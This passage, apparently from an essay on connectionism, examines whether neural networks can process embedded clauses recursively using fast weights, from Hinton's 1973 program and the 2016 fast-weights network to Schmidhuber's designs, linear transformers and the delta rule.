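The program consisted of groups of neurons, and each group could be in one of several states. One group was a level counter, which recorded how deep the current call was. As the program ran, a short-term associative memory linked states that were active together to one another and to the current level. To return from drawing the T, the program subtracted one from the counter and put every other group into a neutral state that meant "I don't know". Over a few iterations, the counter restored the other groups' earlier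 states, and those groups also helped restore one another's. The program then moved on one step, so it drew the bottom stroke instead of a second T.

Hinton described this in 1973, in his first talk to his research group. He doubts that anyone understood it. He remembers being told that anyone who wanted recursion could do it on a computer. He later found the printout of the program at work, but by June 2024 he had not published it.

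The task was easier in two ways than reading a sentence. Nobody knew how to train hidden units (units that are neither inputs nor outputs), so Hinton specified what every group of units should do at every moment. Each group also had a fixed set of possible states, so the memory only had to favour the right one. A trained network's state partway through a sentence may not come from a fixed set.

### Leaving Bill and coming back

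Hinton and Plaut summarized the recursive use in a single paragraph. The fast weights store a procedure's local variables, meaning the values it is working with, and the stage it has reached. The procedure can then call a subprocedure that produces different patterns in the very same units. When the subprocedure finishes, the network reconstructs the caller's state from the temporary memory. They did not specify a cue for this reconstruction. McClelland and Kawamoto, in *Mechanisms of Sentence Processing*, a chapter from 1986, had described Hinton's scheme in more detail, with a pattern for the current level as the cue. Applied to "Bill was annoyed that John disliked Mary", it would work as follows:

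1. The network reads "Bill was annoyed that". The level units hold the pattern for level 1. The other units represent Bill as the person with the feeling, "annoyed" as the relation and an unknown cause. They also record the stage reached, which is that a clause comes next.
2. The network stores this state by adding its outer product with the level 1 pattern to the fast weights. The slow weights stay the same.
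3. The level units change to the pattern for level 2, and the network starts on the new clause. John's pattern overwrites Bill's, and "disliked" overwrites "annoyed". No unit's activity now represents Bill.
4. When the clause ends, slow weights that link neighbouring levels bring back the level 1 pattern. The other units go to a neutral state.
5. The level 1 pattern acts through the fast weights and restores Bill, "annoyed", the unknown cause and the stage reached.
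6. The network marks the clause as done. Otherwise it would be back in the state that made it start a clause, and would try to read another one.

Step 4 would erase John's dislike of Mary along with everything else, but the outer clause needs that information because it is what annoyed Bill. The letter-drawing program doesn't have this problem, since the strokes of the T are already on the page when it finishes. McClelland and Kawamoto explained how to pass information into a subroutine, by carrying over part of the caller's state, but not how to get a result out. A small group of units that the return doesn't change could hold the result. Hinton's reduced descriptions, proposed the following year, would suit this purpose, since they compress a whole clause into a small pattern.

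The cue must be a pattern the network can reproduce after the clause, and it should have little in common with the cue for any other level. If the patterns for levels 1 and 2 are orthogonal, the saved state doesn't disturb the clause about John. If they have length one and a scalar product of 0.5, Bill's state is added at half strength to every step of that clause.

The overlap also causes errors on the return if the network has stored the inner clause. Suppose the network stores its state after every word, much as Hinton's program stored its states continually, and the fast weights lose 10% of their strength with each new word. Bill's pattern fills the group for the person with the feeling during the first four words, and John's fills it during the inner clause. At "that", the link from level 1 to Bill has a strength of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³, or 3.44, and then declines. John's link to level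 2 builds up in the same way, and the level 1 cue activates it at half strength. The support for each name on the return therefore depends on the length of the inner clause.

| Inner clause | Support for Bill | Support for John |
|---|---|---|
| "John disliked Mary" | 2.51 | 1.36 |
| "John disliked his new neighbour Mary" | 1.83 | 2.34 |

After the longer clause, the network would take John to be the one who was annoyed.

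McClelland and Kawamoto recommended using enough units to give each level a very different pattern. People can manage only a few levels, so this would not take many units. Three sets of level units with no unit in common would be enough, and John's support in the table would then be zero.

Other cues can still resemble both clauses. Because the groups in Hinton's program help fill one another in, each restored item becomes a cue for the rest. In "Mary was annoyed that Mary disliked her new neighbour John", the network links Mary to "annoyed" and then, for longer and more recently, to "disliked". Under the same assumptions, but with orthogonal level patterns, the level cue and Mary together give "annoyed" a support of about 2.0, while Mary alone gives "disliked" about 4.1, so the network would restore the right level and person but the wrong feeling.

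Storing the state only when an interruption begins would prevent this error. With one embedded clause, the memory of the sentence would then hold only the outer state. But the network would need to recognize the interruption in time. In the sentence about Bill, the word "that" marks the start of the inner clause, but in "The man the boy kissed moved", nothing marks it until "the boy" begins.

The decay rate is also a compromise. Slower decay would preserve more of the stored information about Bill through a long inner clause, but it would also leave more of that information in the weights when the next sentence begins. The next sentence also starts at level 1, so it uses the same cue. McClelland and Kawamoto warned that earlier states would interfere unless they had almost completely decayed, or the network had erased them, before it used the level again. With 10% decay per word, a state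 stored once keeps 73% of its strength after three words and 12% after 20.

### What McClelland and Kawamoto simulated

Hinton and Plaut cited McClelland and Kawamoto's chapter for "a working simulation of this kind". The network McClelland and Kawamoto simulated did not perform recursion. It assigned roles in single clauses with a verb and one to three noun phrases. For example, it had to treat the boy as the agent in "The boy broke the window" but the rock as the instrument in "The rock broke the window". It received the whole clause at once and could not handle embedded clauses or even passives. McClelland confirmed in 1987 that the model was limited to one clause at a time.

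McClelland and Kawamoto describe the recursive scheme near the end of their chapter, where they consider how later models might handle embedded clauses. They credit it to a personal communication from Hinton, who had implemented "a rudimentary version" in 1973, and note that it had not been applied directly to parsing. They give no results and write that Hinton's processor needed "considerably more development before we will have a working simulation" that could refute the belief that such networks cannot do recursion.

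The working simulation was evidently the program that drew letters, which did not process sentences. The only evidence that it worked comes from Hinton. There is little reason to doubt him, since the task was simple and he had specified every state by hand. But without a published account, no one else can tell how many levels it handled or how often it made mistakes.

McClelland and Kawamoto suspected that people do not parse sentences this way. The outer state is inactive during the inner clause, so the verb "put" could not compete for a later phrase such as "on the table". They mentioned carrying parts of the outer state into the inner clause as one remedy. They also suggested a mechanism without a stack, which would move along the sentence and encode each phrase together with its neighbours. This might rejoin the two halves of a clause after one interruption. After two, the encoding would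 not identify which unfinished clause to resume, and people have trouble at the same point. A network with a separate pattern for each level has no obvious reason to fail there, so it would need a further limit, such as decay or interference, to match human performance.

Christiansen (1992), in *The (Non)Necessity of Recursion in Natural Language Processing*, objected that McClelland and Kawamoto had merely put a standard symbolic method, with a stack and subroutines, into a network. They had only described the method and had reservations about it, but Christiansen's description of the scheme is fair, because the level counter and the saved states function as a stack. Fodor and Pylyshyn could therefore call the network an implementation of a Classical machine. Unlike an ordinary stack, however, the network may return "disliked" in place of "annoyed".

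### Restoring old memories

Hinton and Plaut's own experiment tested a different use of fast weights, restoring old knowledge that later learning had damaged. They compared this to deblurring photographs. Someone who has a sharp and a blurred photograph of the same scene can use the difference between them to correct other pictures from the same badly focused camera.

Hinton and Plaut used a network with ten input units, 100 hidden units and ten output units. It first learned to associate 100 random input patterns with 100 random output patterns, in 1,300 passes through the set. By then the slow weights held all the knowledge. The network then learned five new associations in 400 passes, without practising the old ones, and its performance on the old ones got worse. Finally, Hinton and Plaut retrained it on some of the original 100. At first, the associations they left out improved almost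 as much as the ones they retrained, even when they retrained only ten.

Practising a few old associations pushes all the weights back toward their earlier values, because each association depends on many connections. The fast weights cancel the changes that learning the five new associations made to the slow weights. When the fast weights decay, the new associations return.

Hinton and Plaut also calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network, without hidden units, whose inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Retraining one association improves any other by a quarter as much, on average, as retraining that other one directly. If the network practises 50 out of 100, each of the other 50 gains 50 quarter-shares. Each practised association gains one full share from its own training and 49 quarter-shares from the rest. The ratio of the two gains at the start of retraining is

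(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 0.94.

By the same formula, practising only ten gives a ratio of 0.77. Hinton and Plaut noted that the effect would also occur if the relearning took place in the slow weights. The fast weights make the effect temporary.

This result is useful for recursion because it shows that a network can change its behaviour temporarily without losing its long-term knowledge. But the experiment did not test whether the network can use its current knowledge normally while the overlay is in place. The overlay in deblurring is meant to override recent learning, whereas the sentence about Bill requires the network to understand "John disliked Mary" as well as usual while the same connections hold Bill's state.

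Hinton and Plaut's method of changing the fast weights is also unsuitable for saving an interrupted state. They adjusted both sets of weights by repeatedly comparing the network's outputs with the correct ones. But a network has only one chance to store Bill's state, at the moment of the interruption, and no one supplies the correct answer. Adding an outer product to the fast weights stores the state in one step and needs no correct answer. Ba, Hinton and colleagues used this rule when they returned to the idea in 2016. Irie and Gershman point out that Hinton and Plaut's two sets of weights differed in their learning rates, and that the network did not learn how its fast weights should change. Schmidhuber worked on that problem in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991).

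## The 2016 fast-weights network and its claim to answer the objection

Ba and colleagues built the one-step storage rule into a recurrent network and trained its slow weights in the usual way, adjusting them in small steps to reduce the network's errors. Hinton had chosen every pattern in his letter-drawing program by hand, but in the 2016 network, training determines what the hidden units represent, and the fast weights store the resulting patterns. Ba and colleagues conclude that this answers the objection about copying.

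### Storing and recalling states

The fast weights form a matrix A, with one entry for every pair of hidden units. After each input, the network updates the matrix:

A(t) = λ A(t−1) + η h(t) h(t)ᵀ.

Here h(t) is the current activity vector, η sets how strongly the network stores it, and λ sets how much of the older memory remains after each step. Ba and colleagues generally used η = 0.5 and λ = 0.95. A state therefore enters the memory with a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.475 after one step and to 0.5 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.18, after 20 steps.

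Each state is its own key, as in Hopfield's network, so the network needs a pattern that resembles a stored state in order to recall it. An ordinary recurrent step supplies this pattern:

h₀(t+1) = f( W h(t) + C x(t) ).

The function f leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. (Units that work this way are called ReLUs.) The network then passes this preliminary vector through the fast weights in an inner loop:

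hₛ₊₁(t+1) = f( [W h(t) + C x(t)] + A(t) hₛ(t+1) ).

The part in square brackets stays constant during the loop, so the input and the previous state keep influencing the result while the memory acts on it. After a set number of passes, the result becomes the new state, h(t+1).

We can work out what the memory contributes by following A from the start of a sequence, when it is zero. After the first step, A is η h(1) h(1)ᵀ. The second step multiplies this by λ and adds η h(2) h(2)ᵀ, and so on. After t steps,

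A(t) = η Σ λᵗ⁻ᵗ′ h(t′) h(t′)ᵀ,

where t′ runs over all the steps from 1 to t. Multiplying by the vector in the loop gives

A(t) hₛ = η Σ λᵗ⁻ᵗ′ h(t′) [h(t′)ᵀ hₛ].

The last bracket is a scalar product, which measures how similar an old state is to the current one. The memory adds every earlier state to the input, weighted by similarity and recency. Suppose the current vector has a scalar product of 0.9 with a state from 20 steps ago and 0.4 with a state from one step ago. The old state gets a weight of 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.16, and the recent one gets 0.475 × 0.4 = 0.19, so the recent state has more influence although it is a much worse match.

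Ba and colleagues call this a form of attention to the recent past. In machine learning, attention is a method in which a network takes a weighted mixture of its earlier states. Here the scalar products set the weights, whereas the translation systems of the time used a separate trained computation to set them.

These scalar products can easily become too large. If 100 units each have an activity of 1, the scalar product of the state with itself is 100, so one pass through the fast weights returns the state at 50 times its original strength. A second pass would return it at 2,500 times. Ba and colleagues prevent this with layer normalization. Before applying f, the network subtracts the mean of all the units' summed inputs from each one and divides by their standard deviation, which preserves the pattern of the inputs but removes the effect of their overall size. It then applies a gain and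 a bias learned for each unit.

Other researchers had built networks that learned to operate an external memory, such as a tape or a stack. Ba and colleagues thought it unclear how a brain would implement such devices. They also considered it an advantage that their network stores every state in the same weights, which removes the need to decide when or where to write.

### Four experiments

The first experiment tested whether the network could store and retrieve temporary associations. The network received a string such as "c9k8j3f1??c" one character at a time and had to output 9, the digit after the first c. Ba and colleagues trained it on 100,000 strings and tested it on 20,000. They compared it with a plain recurrent network and with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose gates help it keep information for longer. They also tested an LSTM with a different kind of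 associative memory. The table gives the error rates.

| Network | 20 units | 50 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 62.11% | 60.23% | 0.34% |
| LSTM | 60.81% | 1.85% | 0% |
| LSTM with associative memory | 60.13% | 1.62% | 0% |
| Fast weights | 1.81% | 0% | 0% |

The error rates near 60% suggest that the small networks without fast weights may have kept the digits but lost their bindings to the letters. A network that remembered which four digits it saw, but not which letter came before each, would do best by naming the most frequent digit. It would then be wrong about 62% of the time, about as often as these networks were.

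The fast-weights network can keep the bindings because the slow weights carry c forward by one step, so the state after "c9" contains traces of both characters. When c appears again at the end, the new state partly matches the old one. The memory then adds the whole old state, including its trace of the 9, to the new state.

With 100 units, though, both kinds of LSTM solved the task perfectly without fast weights. One conference reviewer of the paper by Ba and colleagues noted that the advantage seemed to be mostly for small networks, and wondered whether this indicated a larger problem. The result shows that fast weights let a network make better use of few units, but not that a network with plenty of units needs them.

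The second experiment comes closest to recursion. It used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels by 28. The network received each image as a sequence of 24 patches. Some showed a quadrant of the image at reduced resolution, and others showed a quarter of a quadrant in full detail. Every patch was seven pixels by seven, so the network could use the same slow weights for both scales. The network was meant to keep its unfinished result for the coarse view in the fast weights while it processed the details, then retrieve that result and combine it with the result for the details.

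| Network | 50 units | 100 units | 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 12.95% | 1.95% | 1.42% |
| LSTM | 12% | 1.55% | 1.10% |
| Convolutional network | 1.81% | 1.00% | 0.9% |
| Fast weights | 7.21% | 1.30% | 0.85% |

These are again error rates. A convolutional network applies copies of the same weights at many places in an image at once, so it represents the parallel side of Hinton's dilemma, in which a network either duplicates its knowledge or uses one copy repeatedly. With 200 units, the fast-weights network did as well using a single copy. With 50 units, it made four times as many errors as the convolutional network, but far fewer than the LSTM.

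In the third experiment, the network had to classify facial expressions in more than 100,000 photographs as neutral, smile, surprise, squint, disgust or scream. Ba and colleagues trained it on 317 people and tested it on 20 others, so it could not succeed by memorizing individual faces. It had 200 hidden units and again received 24 patches at two scales. The fast-weights network classified 86.34% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 81.32% for the LSTM, 81.11% for the plain recurrent network and 88.23% for the convolutional network. Ba and colleagues suggested that the fixed sequence of patches had limited their network's accuracy by preventing it from focusing on the informative details of a face.

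The last experiment used a game called Catch, in which a ball falls one row at a time down a square screen and the player moves a paddle along the bottom to catch it. The player sees only the first few frames before the screen goes blank, so it has to remember where the ball and the paddle were. One version had 16 rows and went blank after three frames, and the other had 24 rows and went blank after five. Networks with 128 units learned by trial and error, with a reward for each catch. The network with fast weights learned faster than the LSTM and the plain recurrent network, and its lead was greater on the larger screen.

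### Does the network overcome the objection?

Ba and colleagues write in their conclusion that fast weights free the units, which lets a network apply its knowledge recursively. They say this "overcomes the objection" that such models can "only do recursion by storing copies of neural activity vectors". Hinton also said in *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, recorded for a DeepLearning.AI online course, that the paper used fast weights for the kind of recursion he had demonstrated in 1973.

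A reviewer of the paper by Ba and colleagues wrote that the results did not support its claims about cognitive science. The reviewer asked for a task that depended on recursion, or at least one that involved natural language. The network would need to perform well and also make the same mistakes as people, for instance on sentences that mislead readers about their structure. The submitted version presented its main contribution as one to neuroscience and cognitive science. The published version puts machine learning first but still makes the claim about recursion.

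None of the four experiments used sentences, as Synced's *Research Talk Review* (2017) pointed out in its report of a talk by Hinton. The strings of letters and digits have no clauses inside clauses, and Catch has no parts that require the same processing as the whole. *Learning Associative Inference Using Fast Weight Memory* (2020) later listed the 2016 paper among successes on "small toy problems".

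The two image experiments do apply the same knowledge at two scales, but they leave out much of what makes recursion difficult:

- Ba and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrated storage at only one level, although they expected the same fast weights to hold results from several.
- They fixed the order of the patches in advance, so the network never had to decide when to examine a part or when to return to the whole.
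- They gave the network an extra signal that indicated when to store a result. This removes a decision that the network was supposed not to need, since it was meant to store everything.
- The patches came from a grid and did not correspond to natural parts of a digit or a face.

The extra signal also makes the comparison with the LSTM harder to interpret. It gave the fast-weights network information about how the patches were organized, and the paper describes no equivalent for the LSTM. Some of the difference in their results may come from this information rather than from the memory.

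A correct answer at the end also does not show that the network recovered its interrupted state. The network could recognize a 7 by accumulating enough evidence from the patches, without accurately restoring any earlier vector. A direct test would compare the state before the detailed patches with the state after the return. One reviewer asked for an example of the fast weights in operation, which might have helped to settle this.

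The simulation stored copies of the activity vectors instead of the matrix A. The derivation above shows that multiplying by A gives the same result as comparing the current vector with every earlier one. For short sequences, storing the vectors takes less memory. With 24 patches and 200 units, that means storing 4,800 numbers instead of 40,000. It also makes training on many sequences at once practical, since each sequence would otherwise need its own matrix. Storing vectors in the simulation doesn't undermine the claim about brains, because a brain could get the same result using synapses.

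A different kind of copy is harder to dismiss, because the network has to hold W h(t) + C x(t) constant during the inner loop while the activity of the same units changes. A reviewer asked how neurons could do this, since the brain would need to keep that vector somewhere. Ba and colleagues responded with an alternative in an appendix, in which each unit has an extra connection to itself with a weight of 1. The current activity then tends to sustain itself, so the network doesn't need to store the inputs separately. They said this would be much easier to implement in a brain but worked slightly less well, so their experiments used the version that holds the inputs.

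The paper's conclusion is therefore broader than its results, which show that a network can learn by ordinary training to use a store that holds temporary information in its connections, and can retrieve that information by content. This is an advance on the 1973 program, but recursion also requires the network to retrieve the right state at the right time.

### Which state comes back

In "Bill was annoyed that John disliked Mary", the interrupted state is h(4), the state at "that". By the end of the sentence, the memory also holds h(5), h(6) and h(7), which are all more recent. Suppose that every state has length one, and that the cue for the return has a scalar product of a with the interrupted state and b with each state from the inner clause. If the inner clause has n words, the memory adds the interrupted state with a weight of

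η λⁿ a,

and the weights of the inner states add up to

η (1 + λ + … + λⁿ⁻¹) b.

The interrupted state outweighs the others together only if a is several times as large as b. The table shows how many times.

| Inner clause | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.9 | No decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John disliked Mary" (3 words) | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3 |
| "John disliked his new neighbour Mary" (6 words) | 7.2 | 8.8 | 6 |

Slower decay helps only a little, mainly because the network stores a state after every word, so the interrupted state is outnumbered. These figures overstate the competition if the inner states are very different from one another, because they then pull the network in different directions. But the network computes each state from the one before, so neighbouring states are likely to have a lot in common.

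ReLUs also make it hard to keep b small. Their activities are never negative, so two states can be orthogonal only if no unit is active in both. If the units' summed inputs are normally distributed with a mean of zero, as they roughly are under layer normalization before training adjusts the gains and biases, two unrelated states have an average scalar product of about 0.32. This average does not fall as the network grows. Even a perfect cue, with a = 1, would be only about 3.1 times as similar to the interrupted state as to the others, so three words of inner clause would outweigh the interrupted state.

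Layer normalization removes some of this interference by subtracting anything the memory adds equally to all the units, but it can't remove a distinctive pattern that the inner states share with one another and with the cue. The competition is therefore worst when the whole and the part are alike, as in Hinton's example of a room with a picture of another room on its wall. A network that has half-examined the real room may be in much the same state as when it has half-examined the pictured one. If a and b are equal, a single more recent state is enough to outweigh the interrupted one.

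This is a serious difficulty because these are the cases where recursion matters. The more knowledge the whole and the part share, the more useful it is to reuse the network, but the easier it is to recall the wrong state.

Ba and colleagues expected the inner loop to focus the network's attention on the states that best attracted it. But each pass uses the same matrix A, and repeated multiplication by A favours directions that many stored states share, which need not match the interrupted state. The loop seems to make little difference. Ba and colleagues got similar results when they tried more passes on the letter-and-digit task, and Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Learning to update Auto-associative Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, also describe its effect as small. Zhang and Zhou also consider it a limitation that λ and η are fixed in advance and apply equally to every connection, because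 the network then can't learn to keep some information longer than the rest.

In a later experiment, accuracy depended heavily on the order in which items arrived. Keller, Sridhar and Wang (2018), in *Fast Weight Long Short-Term Memory*, repeated the letter-and-digit task with up to 15 pairs, and a fast-weights network with 50 units still answered every test string correctly. When they put all the letters before all the digits, as in "abcd1234??b", where the answer is 2, the network's accuracy fell to 90.9% with four pairs and 29.0% with eight. Doubling the number of units raised the eight-pair accuracy only to 30.5%.

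A network that always output the most frequent of eight random digits would be right about 30% of the time, so the fast-weights network had apparently lost all the bindings. The memory can link two items only if they occur in the same state, so when b and 2 are eight characters apart, the activity of the units has to carry b and its position in the list across the gap. Keller and colleagues also combined fast weights with an LSTM, whose gates are better at carrying information forward. With 50 units, this network reached 93.3% accuracy on eight pairs.

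An interrupted state must likewise contain the cue for the return when the network stores it. The last word of the inner clause cannot be that cue unless something connects it to the outer clause, because the network has not yet read that word when it stores Bill's state.

### What would bring back the right state

One remedy is to reserve some hidden units to mark the depth of the current clause, with different units active at each depth, like the level units in Hinton's scheme. When the clause about John ended, the network would turn on the units for the outer depth and turn off all the others. The cue would then share no active units with the inner states, so b would be zero.

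The slow weights would have to learn this switch and suppress the information about John and Mary in the constant input to the inner loop, which would otherwise push the network back toward the inner clause. Even then, the network would recall a mixture of the sentence's first four states, because they all share the outer pattern. After three words of inner clause, their weights would be 0.37, 0.39, 0.41 and 0.43, so the state at "that" would make up only 27% of the total. Information common to all four states, such as Bill's identity, would probably survive, but the mixture would blur information about how far the sentence had got.

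Storing a state only when an interruption begins would avoid both the mixture and the competition. The extra signal in the image experiments served a similar purpose. But a network that reads sentences would have to generate such a signal itself, and it would lose the advantage of not having to determine when to store a state.

Selective storage would be enough for one interruption but not for two. In "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", the network might store one state at "man" and another at "boy". After "hit", it has to return to the boy. If both states match the cue equally well, the boy's state correctly gets more weight because it is more recent, 0.43 against 0.39 for the man's. After "kissed", the network has to return to the man, but the boy's more recent state still has more weight, 0.41 against 0.37, so the network would treat the boy as the one who moved.

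A stack avoids this by removing each item as it returns it, which programmers call popping. Ba and colleagues described their network as "popping" earlier results from the fast weights, but nothing in the equations removes a particular memory. One reviewer observed that the memory only decays, and that the network would have to subtract the right state to remove it. Unless the network had recalled that state perfectly, the subtraction would leave part of the old memory behind and might damage others. Depth units would solve the problem without subtraction, because the boy and the man would have different cues.

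Most people can't understand that sentence either. A network that stored states selectively but could not remove them would handle one interruption well and fail at the second, as people do. It might model human readers better than a network with a perfect stack, although it would also have to reproduce the particular errors people make.

### Would it be only a stack?

If someone added these remedies and the network learned to understand embedded clauses, that would answer the objection about copying, since the outer state would survive in the connections. But it would not by itself answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity, because the fast weights only store whatever vectors the slow weights produce.

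The network's ability to bind any letter to any digit in the letter-and-digit task is weak evidence of systematicity, because there are only 260 possible pairs and each would have appeared about 1,500 times in training. A test of systematicity would leave some pairs out of training and check whether the network could still bind them.

The slow weights might do better with sentences. As Chalmers points out, Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent network represents "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" with different patterns, because the effect of each word depends on its position. Any such systematicity would come from what the slow weights had learned, and the fast weights would only preserve it.

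Fodor and Pylyshyn could also say that the network implements a Classical machine, because it would save and restore its state as a stack does. In a 2026 interview for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning* podcast, Hinton said that true recursion requires something like a stack, and described his 1973 program as implementing one.

Fodor and Pylyshyn would not object to the physical form of the memory. They note that a Classical machine can use memory registers whose contents are spread over physical space, including registers made from connectionist networks. They also deny that computers from two manufacturers compute differently when they run the same program.

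The 2016 network does not, however, run quite the same program as a machine with a stack. An item on a stack has no effect until the machine retrieves it, whereas every state stored in the fast-weights network influences every later step in proportion to its similarity to the current state. Bill's annoyance can therefore affect how the network interprets the clause about John. This could help with sentences such as "Mary put the book John left on the table", which were a problem for Hinton's earlier scheme. The same influence also causes errors through interference.

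Fodor and Pylyshyn leave some room for this reply. They answer the complaint that symbols in a computer are passive and, for example, do not decay by saying that symbols in a brain must be active in some way. They consider it an empirical question whether a theory of thought or a theory of its implementation should explain that activity. If similarity between clauses affects what people understand, and not just how quickly, the theory of thought would have to include the memory.

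*Connectionist Languages of Thought* separates the question of whether a network has a language of thought, meaning a system of mental symbols with sentence-like structure, from the question of whether it implements a particular design that people had already worked out. The word "implementation" tends to combine the two. Fodor has a stake in the first question but not obviously in the second. A fast-weights network that understood embedded clauses might well have a language of thought, and to that extent it would support him. But it could be a new kind of language of thought, with a memory that no Classical theorist had proposed.

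The more of these remedies the fast-weights answer needs, the less new it would be. Depth units, selective storage and a way to remove old states would each make retrieval more reliable, but also make the memory more like an ordinary stack. The 2016 network has none of them built in, so it is the clearest alternative to a stack but also the network most likely to retrieve the wrong state, such as returning to John when it should return to Bill.

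## Networks that learn what to write into their fast weights

The 2016 network cannot learn what to store, under which key, or when to delete it. Schmidhuber had already published a design in 1991 that could learn what to store and when.

### A slow network that programs a fast one

Schmidhuber used two networks, neither of which feeds its activity back into itself. At each step, the slow network reads the input and outputs changes to the weights of the fast network, which produces the answer. Anything the system remembers from one step to the next is therefore stored in the fast weights.

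This changes the recursion problem, because no activity vector carries information forward and so none has to be saved when the clause about John begins. But what the slow network wrote about Bill must still remain intact after it writes about John and Mary.

The most direct way to specify the changes is to give the slow network one output unit for every fast weight. If the fast network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the slow network then needs a million output units. Schmidhuber's alternative needs only 2,000, one for each input and output of the fast network. Each fast weight changes by the product of the two slow-network outputs assigned to the units it connects. Together, the changes form the outer product of two vectors, a value and a key.

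The slow network learns which keys and values to produce through ordinary training. An answer depends on the fast weights, which depend on what the slow network wrote earlier, so training can trace an error back to that earlier write.

Schmidhuber's student Klaus Bergner tested the idea with a task in which a driver has to remember where the car is parked. The fast network had one input unit, named WHERE-IS-MY-CAR?, and three output units for three parking slots. When the driver parked, the slow network received a brief signal for the slot, along with three distracting inputs that switched on and off at random. After a delay of unpredictable length, the fast network had to indicate the slot. The system learned the task within 6,000 steps.

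This test was very small, with only three fast weights, and it used the version with a separate output unit for each weight. Bergner tried the outer-product version on a simpler task, detecting the first B after each A, which it learned in 800 steps instead of 300. Still, the parking system learned to ignore irrelevant inputs and to change a binding whenever the car moved. The 2016 network can't learn to do either with its memory.

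*Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) pointed out that a single weight might be enough to store temporary information that would otherwise take a whole unit. Schmidhuber (1993) described a recurrent version in *Reducing the ratio between learning complexity and number of time-varying variables*. Irie and Gershman treat the 2016 network as a special case of the recurrent version, with the same activity vector serving as both key and value.

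A network with separate keys and values could in principle learn the remedies that the 2016 network lacked. When the network reads "that", its slow weights could produce a key that marks the outer clause and a value that records Bill, his annoyance and the missing cause. For words that need no storage, they could produce a value near zero. Training is not guaranteed to find this arrangement, but nobody has to build it in by hand.

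### The same equations as a transformer

In its modern form, the slow network has three tables of slow weights, K, V and Q. They turn the input x(t) into a key, a value and a query, which is the cue for recall:

k(t) = K x(t),  v(t) = V x(t),  q(t) = Q x(t).

The network then adds the new pair to the fast weights F and reads from them:

F(t) = F(t−1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ,  y(t) = F(t) q(t).

*Learning to Control Rapidly Changing Synaptic Connections* (Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) notes that the separate query came from the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models since 2017. For each new word, a transformer compares the query with the keys of all the words so far, giving each key a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The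 transformer then outputs the weighted average of the values.

Without softmax, the scores themselves are the weights, and the output is

y(t) = Σ v(t′) [k(t′)ᵀ q(t)],

where t′ runs over all the steps so far. As with the 2016 network, moving the brackets doesn't change the result:

y(t) = [Σ v(t′) k(t′)ᵀ] q(t) = F(t) q(t).

The first version needs a list of keys and values, and the second needs only one matrix. A transformer without softmax therefore computes the same outputs as a network with fast weights.

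Schlag and colleagues' 2021 paper is about this equivalence, but parts of the idea are older. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits the 2016 fast-weights paper with linking attention to Schmidhuber's networks. It credits Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues, who introduced the "linear transformer" in 2020, with converting a transformer's attention into a layer with fast weights. Hinton asked in 2022 whether fast weights could mimic a simplified transformer, and Irie and Gershman answer that they can.

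### What a standard transformer keeps

Softmax makes retrieval much more selective. Suppose the state at "that" has a score of 8 with the query, and the states for "John", "disliked" and "Mary" each have a score of 4. Without softmax, the state at "that" gets 8/20, or 40% of the total weight, so the three states of the inner clause together outweigh it. With softmax, it gets 95%. Doubling the length of the query would leave the 40% unchanged but raise the 95% to more than 99.8%. A transformer can therefore pick out one state from many similar ones, whereas a matrix of fast weights returns a blend.

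But softmax works on each score separately, so the transformer can't add its memories together in advance. It has to keep a key and a value for every past word, in every layer. These are fixed recodings of the earlier activity vectors, and the network never has to rebuild them from a shared store. In the terms of the recursion objection, a transformer keeps copies. However well it handles embedded clauses, it doesn't show that a network can do so without copying.

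An attention layer's store also grows with the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory that different types of layer need. For a text of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), one layer of ordinary attention holds 268 million numbers, or about 8,200 per token. Their fast-weight layer holds about 550,000 numbers, however long the text is. The attention layer's store is therefore the larger of the two once the text passes 67 tokens.

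A fast weight memory of fixed size can hold only a limited number of pairs. Schlag and colleagues tested how many pairs additive fast weights could store and recall when the keys had 64 components. Errors began at about 60 pairs, close to the theoretical limit of 64, while softmax attention handled about 500.

### Replacing an old binding

The additive rule also has trouble when a role's filler changes. Suppose the key for the car's location is (0.6, 0.8), and the vectors for two parking slots are (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0). When the driver parks in the first slot, the fast weights become a matrix with the rows (3, 4), (0, 0) and (0, 0). If the driver later parks in the second slot, the additive rule changes the rows to (3, 4), (3, 4) and (0, 0). Multiplying this matrix by the key gives (5, 5, 0), the sum of both slots, instead of the second slot alone.

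The delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960, avoids this by first checking what the memory already holds under the key. Schlag and colleagues used it to update fast weights:

F(t) = F(t−1) + β [v(t) − F(t−1) k(t)] k(t)ᵀ.

The bracket contains the difference between the new value and the old one, and the slow network chooses β, the strength of the correction. For the parked car:

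1. Multiplying the fast weights by the key gives the old value, (5, 0, 0).
2. The difference between the new value and the old one is (−5, 5, 0).
3. With β = 1, the network adds the outer product of this difference and the key, which has the rows (−3, −4), (3, 4) and (0, 0).
4. The fast weights now have the rows (0, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 0), and the key retrieves (0, 5, 0), the second slot.

With β = 0.5, the key would retrieve (2.5, 2.5, 0), halfway between the two slots. Memories under orthogonal keys don't change, but overlapping keys still cause interference. If the key for the driver's bicycle had a scalar product of 0.5 with the key for the car, moving the car would shift the bicycle's remembered position by half as much.

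The delta rule can also delete a memory. Writing a value of zero with β set to 1 removes whatever the fast weights hold under the key. The 2016 network had no such operation. In "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", a network with separate keys for each depth could recover the boy's state after "hit", delete it after "kissed", and then recover the man's. It would need only the key to delete the boy's state, not an exact copy of that state.

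Schlag and colleagues tested the delta rule on sequences of 40 pairs drawn from 20 keys, so many keys received a new value partway through. The network had to return the latest value for a key. The additive rule failed, and the delta rule did better than the other rules they tried.

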